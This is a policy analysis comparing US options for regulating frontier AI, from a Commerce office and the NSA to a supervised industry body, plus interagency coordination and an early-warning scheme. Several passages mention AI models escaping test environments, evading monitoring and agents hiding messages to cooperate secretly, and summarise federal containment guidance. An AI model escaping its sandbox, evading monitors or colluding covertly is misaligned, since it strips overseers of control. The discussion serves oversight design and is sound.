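In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King released a framework comparing bodies that could oversee AI. The announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI. Under the framework, developers would have needed a licence before releasing a frontier model, and the licence would have determined how widely they could share it.

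The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), lists four options:

1. A new interagency body, modelled on the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks.
2. The Commerce Department, using its standards institute and its export-control bureau.
3. The Energy Department, which has powerful computers, the national laboratories and long experience with secret nuclear data.
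4. A new agency, because frontier models pose risks that do not fit existing jurisdictions.

The senators did not rank the four options, but they said each would need AI scientists and specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, with some staff on loan from other agencies.

By December 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King had chosen the Commerce Department. With Senator Maggie Hassan, they introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office there, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office. The White House would have nominated an under secretary for AI safety to lead it, MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce* reports. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 5616* (2024), went to the Senate commerce committee on December 19 and died when that Congress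 ended 15 days later.

### Commerce

Commerce is still the most popular choice among people who want to use an existing department. It has CAISI, which already knows the developers and their models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Sexton thinks authority over model releases would fit well with the bureau's work on advanced chips. According to Thomas, OpenAI also sees CAISI as the core to build around.

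The FRONTIER Act keeps the work in Commerce but gives it to a new under secretary for AI security. One line in the bill's definitions creates the post and lets the commerce secretary fill it. The department's other under secretaries are presidential nominees whom the Senate must confirm. The new one would have at least as much responsibility, including these duties:

- write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks
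- write the rules for IVOs, then license and supervise them
- set up confidential channels for incident and risk reports
- receive the unredacted versions of developers' reports
- advise the secretary on emergency orders

Most of the regulations would be due 180 days after the bill became law. If the secretary took three months to appoint somebody to lead the office, half of that time would be gone before the office hired any lawyers. The bill has no section setting up the office, authorises no money for it, gives it no special hiring powers and lets it charge only limited fees. It does not mention CAISI.

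This is odd because the same sponsors published a much better version seven weeks earlier. Their June draft would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would also have let CAISI charge fees to IVOs and large developers, and pay critical technical experts more than the government's standard pay scale, the General Schedule, allows.

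Thomas puts the annual cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million, so at market rates CAISI's $15 million budget would pay for 15 engineers and leave nothing for computing. With $100 million, CAISI could hire 60 and have $40 million left for everything else. The comparison is crude, since many people accept less to work in government. But the standard government pay scale stops at about $200,000, and CAISI lost two of its most prominent people, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, around the time the FRONTIER Act appeared. Sexton notes that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also wants CAISI to have at least $100 million, which makes funding one of the less partisan parts of the debate.

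A harder objection is that the Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, and Thomas describes it as leaning towards industry. CAISI is also part of a standards institute that does not regulate anyone. Companies may be more open with testers who cannot punish them, and they could become less open if the same office began issuing designations.

Thomas would deal with this by splitting CAISI. Its testing of unreleased models and its coordination with other agencies would move to a new regulator elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Its work on standards, international cooperation and foreign models would stay where it is. This seems sensible, but splitting an office that is already short of experts could leave both halves too weak. Congress would need to fund a larger staff before the split.

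### The NSA and the Energy Department

The NSA could apply a cyber threshold sooner than anyone else because it is already familiar with the hardest part of the work. It has hackers with security clearances, secure buildings and, under Executive Order 14409, the job of deciding which models are covered frontier models.

But the NSA also benefits from unpatched flaws, and its secrecy makes its decisions hard to challenge. In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, recommends against putting a regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It says legal rules about "US Persons" would make it difficult for them to deal with American AI companies.

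Those rules restrict how intelligence agencies gather and use information about Americans. They are probably not a serious obstacle when a developer volunteers its own model for testing, as the current order allows. Compulsory inspections, demands for records and fines would be a much larger change for an agency whose main job is to spy on foreigners.

Keeping the intelligence agencies out altogether would also be a mistake. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, and two co-authors warn that an evaluation body with too many ties to those agencies could become their subsidiary without their usual safeguards. They also warn that too few ties might leave capabilities unexamined that an adversary then discovers first. They add that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the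 world's most attractive targets for spies. These risks favour having a civilian agency make the rules, with the NSA testing models and advising.

The Department of Energy is a civilian agency, and many of its staff have security clearances. Contractors run most of its national laboratories, so the scientists there are not on the government's standard pay scale. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests that government examiners could use a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers. That would address CAISI's worst shortage, which is staff, without requiring a new agency.

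Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy to run a new evaluation programme under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has not become law. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how the programme would work. MIRI believes that advanced AI could cause human extinction and strongly supports the bill. Before deploying an advanced system, a developer would have to give the programme the system's training data, weights, architecture and interface. The programme would look for threats to infrastructure, help with weapons, scheming by models and loss of human control.

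Within 360 days, Congress would receive a detailed plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. The bill also lets officials consider nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence. It therefore has the Department of Energy gather evidence and leaves the final choice of regulator for later.

That order is reasonable, but the bill has two weaknesses. MIRI points out that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use, so officials would learn about a dangerous model only when its developer was ready to deploy it. Collecting the weights of every advanced model would also create a much more valuable target than collecting test reports would. Testers could usually work on the developer's secure computers instead.

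Thomas thinks the Department of Energy lacks a regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. This is a little unfair, since the department maintains nuclear weapons and writes binding efficiency standards for appliances, but he is right that it has little experience supervising software companies. The case for its laboratories doing the testing is stronger than the case for its headquarters writing the rules.

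### A new commission

ControlAI proposed taking CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, out of the Commerce Department and making it an independent agency. The president would nominate commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Fees from developers would pay for the agency, much as drug companies' fees help pay for the Food and Drug Administration.

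The agency would issue three kinds of licence:

- for training a model with more than 10^25 operations
- for running a data centre above a set computing capacity
- for building an application on a licensed model

It could also ban certain capabilities even in smaller models, including unauthorised self-replication, escape from a test environment and the ability to improve other AI. An expert board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

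ControlAI's proposal is much broader than a mandate for cyber capabilities. Its ban on AI that improves AI would now forbid a growing share of the leading developers' ordinary research. It handles smaller models better than the FRONTIER Act does, because a dangerous model would not be exempt just because it used less computing power. ControlAI admits in a footnote that moving the institute out of Commerce has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that Congress could reasonably keep it there or move it to Energy or Homeland Security.

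*Trump v. Slaughter* removes much of what the commission was supposed to add, because staggered terms and party balance work only if the president cannot remove commissioners at will. Bernie Sanders has instead proposed a new cabinet department and wants a pause on AI until it exists, according to Gadinis. The ruling makes less difference to his plan, since a cabinet department would not have been independent anyway. Delays in setting up the department would matter far more under his plan, because they would prolong the pause.

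In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues had earlier argued against an AI "super-regulator". At least eight federal agencies already had some authority over AI, so Congress would have to separate the new agency's powers from theirs. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went to work in government, and a new agency might hire its few experts away from existing agencies. The new agency would also know little about medical devices, employment or finance.

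The last point is weaker for capability designation, because an office that tests whether models can break into computers does not need to understand hiring law. The shortage of experts is more serious for a narrow agency, because developers would also want to hire nearly everyone it needs.

### How long new agencies take

President George W. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act in November 2002, and most of the 22 agencies that formed the Department of Homeland Security joined it the following March. Moving about 170,000 employees under one secretary was easier than making the merger work. The Government Accountability Office warned that large reorganisations can take five to seven years to work, and put the department on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003. Some of the department's management problems were still on the list in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that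 setting up the department would cost about $3 billion over five years.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a closer comparison because it was smaller and had a more specialised job. Congress created it in July 2010, and it opened a year later with powers and staff from existing regulators. It had no director for its first six months, so it could not use its new authority over many nonbank lenders. It committed roughly $120 million in its first fiscal year. Its main mortgage rules came out in January 2013, two and a half years after the law, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

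CAISI's history suggests that an office inside an existing department can start faster. The Biden administration announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and nine months later it had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements were voluntary, and binding rules would have taken longer. If a new AI agency took as long to issue its main rules as the consumer bureau took to issue its mortgage rules, a law passed in January 2027 would lead to rules in July 2029. By then, developers would probably have replaced the models Congress had in mind several times.

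The consumer bureau also shows that a special source of money can do little to protect an agency from a president. Its budget comes from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual appropriations process, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop most work and declined to request more money. The head of an AI agency funded by developers' fees could similarly halt its work by refusing to collect or spend them.

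### A supervised industry body

Thomas argues that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could recover some of the independence that agencies have lost. Developers would have to join a private body like FINRA, with a government agency as its supervisor. His design is the most detailed available:

| Part | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|
| Membership | Every developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations; the supervisor can change the threshold and designate firms that try to avoid it |
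| Board | Independent governors outnumber industry ones by two or three; staggered terms of more than four years |
| Rules | The body drafts them and the supervisor approves them; if the body misses a deadline, the supervisor can write its own |
| Enforcement | Staff audit developers and test models, including those for internal use; appeals go to the board, the supervisor and then federal court |
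| Money | A levy on companies that sell computing power |
| Foreign developers | Must follow the rules but get no vote |

The levy is well designed because no single developer would control much of the body's income. If providers sold $200 billion of computing in a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $200 million, about 13 times CAISI's budget. The providers would pass the cost on, so users of foreign and open-weight models on American computers would contribute too.

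The board would choose its own independent governors, each of whom would need the votes of a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. Thomas wants people whom both sides respect, but this rule would give developers a veto over the independent governors who oversee them. On a board with FINRA's current 12 public and 10 industry seats, five industry governors could block any independent candidate. Giving industry a say in the nominations but no veto would be safer.

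The body would also be less independent than Thomas hopes. Only the board could remove its members, but the supervisor could veto candidates, reject rules and refuse to approve the budget. The president can fire the head of the supervising agency, so the White House could get the supervisor to block the body's budget without dismissing anyone on its board. This would take longer than firing a commissioner and would leave a public record, which would give the body some extra protection.

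Thomas considers several supervisors for an SRO. The Securities and Exchange Commission knows how to oversee one but cannot evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. Treasury does too little related technical work, and a committee like FSOC would be cumbersome. He chooses a separate regulator in Commerce, built from part of CAISI. Even with an SRO, Congress would still have to fund a competent agency, because someone in government would have to recognise a bad rule or a careless test.

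His best argument for an SRO is that Congress has never let a direct regulator pay $1 million salaries, collect fees and skip the usual rulemaking delays all at once, though in theory it could. He is right about the full combination, but Congress has granted parts of it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency funds itself with fees from banks and sets its own pay scale. The June draft would have let CAISI collect fees and pay higher salaries.

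### The Google and Hassabis versions

Google published its own plan for a FINRA-like body in June. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later be required for deployment in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

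Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, followed with an essay on July 14. He wanted a board of independent technical experts, industry funding and help from the national laboratories in designing tests. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the plan. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

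Their agreement made a voluntary start easier to imagine, but it is also a reason for caution, since the companies that would have to obey the rules all liked the idea. Thomas points out that the industry proposals contain little about who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that disobeyed. He would prefer board members with judgment, political sense and experience of confronting powerful companies, because they would approve rules and settle disputes. He doubts that the board needs eminent scientists.

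### Objections to self-regulation

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts a limited role for a self-regulatory organization (SRO), but in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) he warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. An SRO with so few members could easily do this. If six developers wrote the entry rules, they might make entry expensive for a seventh.

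Nguyen and his co-authors compare industry funding with the credit-rating business, in which companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. Those ratings lost much of their credibility in the 2008 crisis. Nguyen's team would spend AI companies' money on shared testing tools and keep it away from the people who decide what "safe" and "tested" mean. The distinction is useful because a developer that pays for computers has less influence than one that pays the people setting the pass mark. The team also doubts that allied governments would accept an American industry body as an international referee.

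Under ARI's blueprint, the government would control standards, penalties and the final judgment of whether a developer's precautions are adequate. ARI rejects what it calls a "self-regulating guild", but private assessors could take over some routine checks once enough good ones existed. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no assessor could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* likewise calls for representative government, rather than companies acting alone, to decide how to manage frontier risks.

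Guha and colleagues suggest another arrangement, modelled on the board that has overseen auditors of listed companies since the Enron accounting scandal. The board inspects the auditors' work instead of repeating it. Research suggests that these inspections improved audits, but the board still expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. A similar board could supervise the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, though the 40% figure suggests that a licence would not be proof of an IVO's competence.

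Gadinis proposes a private standards board with a corps of auditors instead of a new federal regulator. His example is international accounting. A committee of the accounting profession began writing standards in 1973, and by 2001 its successor had full-time members who had given up their ties to accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

The accounting example offers only limited reassurance. The profession took 28 years to create an independent board, and by Gadinis's own account it did so after the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its standards without one. A strong public regulator was therefore part of the solution. Accounting standard-setters also don't have to stop dangerous products within days.

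### What became of the Treasury-linked proposal

In mid-July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the version in Claims Journal, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. Wall Street firms wanted protection from cyberattacks, while developers wanted something more predictable than June's export controls. The plan did not specify how to test models, who would pay or what the commission would do.

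Officials then drafted an executive order based on the idea and circulated it inside the administration. The order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September Gadinis was still describing a Treasury plan, but the industry body would now report to a Treasury official, which would have brought the body closer to the White House than in the original version.

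Trump seemed to reject the whole approach on September 14, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six companies. There is no sign that the administration had created an SRO by early December, so Hassabis will almost certainly miss his target.

Only Congress, not an executive order, could compel developers to join an agreement on standards or give its rules the force of law. Thomas thinks a president could still use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and shield it from antitrust claims. Agencies could then buy only from companies that followed the resulting standards.

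Senate negotiators were working on another route, a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Gadinis says Thune wants an office that could block a release. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described agreement as elusive and said Trump still opposed regulation.

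### The options compared

| Criterion | Commerce | NSA | Energy | New commission | Supervised industry body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Good but thin | Strongest in hacking | Strong laboratories | None at first | Strong if it pays market rates |
| Clearances | Some staff | Nearly all staff | Many laboratory staff | Slow to build | Slow to build |
| Power to make rules | Needs a new statute | Needs one, and fits badly | Needs a new statute | Comes with its founding law | Needs a statute and a supervisor |
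| Independence | Low | Low | Low | Low since June | Partial |
| Speed of creation | Probably months | Already testing | Perhaps a year | Probably two years or more | Voluntary in months, binding in years |
| Stable funding | Weak now | Strong | Fairly strong | Good with fees | Good with a levy |
| Resistance to capture | Moderate | High, but has its own interest in flaws | Moderate | Depends on appointments | Weakest |

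The entries on existing skill, clearances and legal power rest mostly on evidence. The low score for agencies' independence does too, because the Supreme Court has settled who can fire their leaders. CAISI's budget is known to be small, but how much it needs depends on how many models it must test and how quickly.

The speeds are predictions from a few cases. The consumer bureau had far more staff and rules to inherit than an AI commission would, so two years may be optimistic, but an AI commission would supervise only perhaps a dozen companies. The scores for capture are the least certain, since nobody has run an SRO for an industry with so few members and such large stakes. Thomas's view that the board would resist political pressure is also a prediction, and a future president might test it quickly.

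Commerce looks like the best place to start, provided Congress restores the funding and hiring powers from the June draft and requires the Senate to confirm the official in charge. Without those changes, the FRONTIER Act would give one of the most demanding jobs in government to an office set out in a single line of text. Congress could add an industry body later, once the government has enough experts to supervise it.

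## How several agencies share one mandate

Several agencies will have to share the mandate, as they already share the parts that exist, because even a well-funded regulator in the Commerce Department could not carry it out alone. Its testers might find that a model can take over water pumps, but they could not order a utility to disconnect those pumps or send examiners into a bank. If Congress moved all those powers into one agency, it would also have to move the bank examiners and grid engineers, whom their present agencies need for ordinary work.

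| Step | Who can act now | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model | CAISI, by agreement; the NSA, with its secret benchmark | No routine power to make a developer hand over a model |
| Designate it | The NSA's director | Designation brings no binding duties |
| Receive a report of a dangerous capability | California officials, for some risks from internal use | Developers need not tell any federal office |
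| Stop a model | Commerce, through export controls | No clear power over use by Americans |
| Coordinate patches | The Treasury-led clearinghouse | Voluntary, with no money of its own |
| Warn operators | CISA, the Treasury and the other sector agencies | No duty to warn and no deadline |
| Order operators to act | Bank supervisors; the TSA for pipelines; the energy secretary in a declared grid emergency | Doubtful power over water, and slow rules for hospitals |
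| Check the repairs | Each sector's regulator | Nobody adds up the results |

The worst gaps in the agencies' authority are where officials would have to compel a developer or a small utility to act. By contrast, at least half a dozen agencies could warn operators about a new capability, and each can assume that another will do it.

### Legal devices for sharing a decision

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi wrote the standard account of this problem, *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). They argued that Congress often gives several agencies overlapping or connected jobs, and that coordinating the agencies is often more practical than merging them or removing the overlap. Good coordination can save effort and improve decisions, but it takes staff time, and agencies can use it to hide who made a choice. The coordination methods they discussed, plus a voting council, cover most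 of Congress's options for AI.

| Device | What it requires | Time | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The deciding agency must hear another's views but can reject them | Days or weeks | Clear, if the agency publishes its reasons |
| Required concurrence | Nobody can act until another agency agrees | No limit unless the law sets one | Each agency can blame the other |
| Joint rule | Agencies write and adopt the same rule | Often a year or more | Public comment and court review, but shared blame |
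| Memorandum of understanding | Agencies write down who will do what | Weeks to years | Weak, since courts rarely enforce one |
| Council with votes | A set majority of agency heads must agree | Days to more than a year | Good, if members publish votes and dissents |
| White House coordinator | An official close to the president settles disputes | Possibly hours | Weak, because much of the advice stays secret |

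A duty to consult other agencies can constrain a regulator even when those agencies cannot block its decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must consult bank regulators before it adopts certain rules. If one of them objects in writing, the bureau can still adopt the rule, but it must publish a description of the objection and an explanation of its decision with the rule.

Joint rules can be quick when the agencies want the same thing. The EPA and the federal road-safety agency announced a plan for joint car emissions and fuel economy standards in May 2009 and finished them the following April. Five financial regulators had a much harder time with the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. They approved it in December 2013, more than two years after the Dodd-Frank Act's deadline.

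Agencies are also slow to agree on memoranda that have to settle who is in charge. The same act gave the energy and derivatives regulators 180 days to agree on how to handle their overlapping powers. They signed in January 2014, almost three years late. An AI law that required Commerce and the NSA to work out their roles in a memorandum could easily lead to a similar delay.

Freeman and Rossi saw the president as well placed to make agencies cooperate. Later scholars have examined more closely how that affects the balance of power. Daphna Renan argued in *Pooling Powers* (2015) that a president can combine one agency's legal authority with another's expertise to do what neither could do alone. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse fits this description because the White House said it would use the government's "existing authorities and resources". Bijal Shah, in *Congress's Agency Coordination* (2019),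 placed more emphasis on Congress, which can limit presidential control by writing the terms of coordination into a statute. Her point matters more now that the president can remove the heads of nearly all the agencies involved.

### A dispute over warning the banks

Suppose CAISI's testers find that an unreleased model can break into Northgate, a fictional payment program that 3,000 banks use. Northgate's maker needs 14 days to write a patch. The Treasury wants to tell every bank immediately so they can take affected servers offline. The NSA has seen foreign hackers probing the same software and wants to keep watching them. It also expects a warning to that many banks to leak within hours.

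| Rule in the statute | When the banks hear | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The Treasury decides after consulting the NSA | Tuesday | The Treasury dismisses a good reason for secrecy |
| The NSA decides after consulting the Treasury | Perhaps when the patch is ready, 14 days later | The NSA gives too little weight to the banks |
| The Treasury and the NSA must both agree | Whenever one gives way | Delay works as a veto |
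| CISA leads and must decide within 48 hours | Wednesday | CISA decides before it fully understands the evidence |

Consultation leads to opposite results depending on who makes the final decision, so Congress has to decide whose judgment it trusts on each question. Only requiring agencies to consult leaves that undecided. The NSA's director already decides which models are covered frontier models, but that authority should not automatically include control over warnings to banks.

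Requiring the NSA's concurrence would best protect its sources. But if hackers broke into a bank on day ten, the Treasury could blame the NSA for blocking the warning, the NSA could blame the Treasury for refusing a narrower one, and a court would have no final decision to review.

If CISA led, the NSA would have until Wednesday to explain what it would lose if the banks were warned. CISA could then tell banks to disconnect the Northgate servers without mentioning the model or the foreign hackers. A leak would still point attackers towards Northgate, so the NSA would lose something. If each bank needed a day to act, its servers would be exposed for three days from Monday. That is one day more than if the Treasury decided alone, but at least 11 fewer than if everyone waited for the patch.

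Agencies can concur quickly under pressure. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, and by Sunday evening the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary had each given the approval the law requires to protect the bank's uninsured depositors. But they broadly agreed on the danger and knew that banks would open on Monday morning. Northgate involves neither broad agreement on the danger nor such a clear deadline.

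Having a lead agency decide by a deadline therefore seems the best rule for warnings. Under the statute, the limited warning should go out automatically if CISA misses the deadline, because otherwise an overworked office could withhold it by doing nothing. The NSA could have one short extension if its director gave written reasons, which the congressional intelligence committees would see. Requiring concurrence would suit a narrower question, such as whether the warning can include details that would expose an intelligence source.

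### The accord and the task force

The present arrangement relies mainly on the White House. Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on September 29, 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

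On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its members also include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. By December, Stan was describing Clayton as the chair and Ferguson as one of three vice chairs, alongside Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

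The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. Gold counts the 120 days from that date, which makes the report due on February 12, 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it due on February 1. The members also asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.

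Kupor told Axios that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among agencies, though he said it was too early to know. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Clayton's job is to bring the members together. However, he would not be neutral in a dispute like the one over Northgate, because the NSA belongs to the intelligence community that he leads. The National Cyber Director would be a better referee for such disputes.

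The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies accepted five:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

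The controls are meant to stop models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would address escapes from test environments but do much less about a customer who deliberately uses a model to attack a bank.

None of this is binding, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Each company's standards are due about two weeks before the task force's report, so companies will have to write them before officials say what they think the government should require.

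Broken promises could still have legal consequences, because the FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers, and investors can sue over false statements. Curi reports that Kupor and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards create securities-law risks that rival traditional oversight. This is partly right, since a company that lied about an audit could be in serious legal trouble. But securities law generally does not punish a company for weak safety controls if it describes them honestly.

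The binding duties come from outside the accord. The June executive order binds federal agencies, CISA's directives bind civilian federal agencies, and state laws bind some developers. Banks must follow their supervisors' orders whether or not an AI company has signed the accord.

### What Congress can see

A White House coordinator can act quickly, but outsiders have trouble finding out who made a decision. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to ask the administration which agencies and officials decide on restrictions, under what legal authority, and how a company can appeal. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, had to go to six senior officials in the White House and three departments. The senators also asked how the government records changes that it informally asks a developer to make. Without a written order, a court could not easily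 review such requests.

The Information reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier. The move may help test results reach the people who can act on them, but it also makes it easier for the White House to influence what the testers report.

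Openness already appears to be suffering. In a June letter published by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Whatever the reason, smaller banks and utilities without White House contacts lost a public source of information about the models.

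### The Cantwell–Rounds letter and the October guidance

On October 13, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, asked Clayton and Kratsios for a national response built around standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. They cited a review of tens of thousands of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or otherwise behaved unexpectedly, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Those incidents are under examination, and many may turn out to be minor.

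The senators wanted CAISI to lead on standards and to have more money and experts. The Energy Department and the national laboratories would also test models, while the NSA, the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation could help develop defensive tools. The senators also wanted to open testing to universities and other qualified outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

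The case for outside testers is strong because AI companies and the auditors they choose do almost all current testing. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that his group had investigated the Hugging Face hack at OpenAI's invitation and that nondisclosure agreements limited what its researchers could say. A federal laboratory with its own right of access would not need an invitation. But more testers will also produce more conflicting results, so one office would need to compare them and decide which to act on.

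Three agencies showed within days that they could work together. On October 16 CISA, the NSA and CAISI published joint guidance on keeping models inside their test environments. They advised developers to:

- build technical barriers around the environment, and monitor it from outside
- search it for hidden messages or programs that AI agents could use to cooperate in secret
- have people as well as AI systems test the controls, and avoid relying only on AI to watch other AI
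- let independent auditors assess the controls
- decide in advance when to shut down a test or model, and have senior executives approve decisions to pause or restart

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the agencies' joint advice as the federal government's most detailed on the subject. The advice came about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, much faster than most joint rules. It brought together an agency that defends networks, one that attacks them and one that tests models, which suggests that agencies with different missions can agree on technical questions.

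But the guidance is voluntary, which probably made agreement easier. None of the three agencies had to give up a power, and no developer had a reason to sue. The agencies would find it harder to agree on a rule that stopped tests, or on which of them would enforce it.

### An early-warning system based on bank supervision

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes assigning responders before an emergency. The idea comes from the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, when bank regulators began paying more attention to risks building up across the whole financial system. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, since these are often the most capable versions and face the fewest rules.

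The first layer would handle reports of dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches and hidden faults in a model's training. It would follow the pattern of the 2024 plan by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, where anyone who finds a problem reports it to a coordinator that alerts defenders. In the American version, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports and CAISI would assess the technical evidence. The coordinator would then send each report to a standing group for cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage.

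Each group would already have a playbook covering steps such as isolating a network, cutting off access or telling the National Security Council. The group would include government evaluators, outside experts and rotating company staff, who would have to step aside in cases involving their employer.

The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see. For example, if the same kind of jailbreak worked on models from two developers within one reporting period, that would trigger a wider alert. Looking for such patterns would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the reported technique revealed anything special about Fable 5.

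The second layer would set safeguards using three scores. The first, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, with autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.5, scores 9 × 10^25. In a sealed test environment, its reach might fall to 0.01, which would cut the score to one-fiftieth of that, or 1.8 × 10^24. The Hugging Face hack shows the danger of relying on the lower score, because a model's reach can jump when it escapes. Mehta partly addresses this by setting a minimum reach for any model above a capability threshold.

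The second score counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours by a fully independent team count as 100 if the team has full access to the model, but as 20 if it can only send the model questions. The third measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. A model with a high potential for damage, little testing or inconsistent behaviour would need stronger controls, such as tighter isolation or an independent audit. Controls would also tighten when the whole industry was advancing quickly.

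Mehta acknowledges that neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor CAISI has the power to require these reports or enforce the controls, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta treats the choice of those two offices as a hypothesis to test with the people involved. The bureau is an awkward recipient for voluntary reports because it belongs to the department that shut down Anthropic's models in June. A company might tell CAISI more if the law barred the bureau from using a good-faith report as the only basis for a penalty.

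A later government could also turn a voluntary reporting system into a tool for surveillance or for punishing companies it disliked. Mehta would limit what the coordinator collects and how officials can use it, allow court review, and require periodic renewal by Congress. The system needs these limits from the start because companies can't take back information they have shared.

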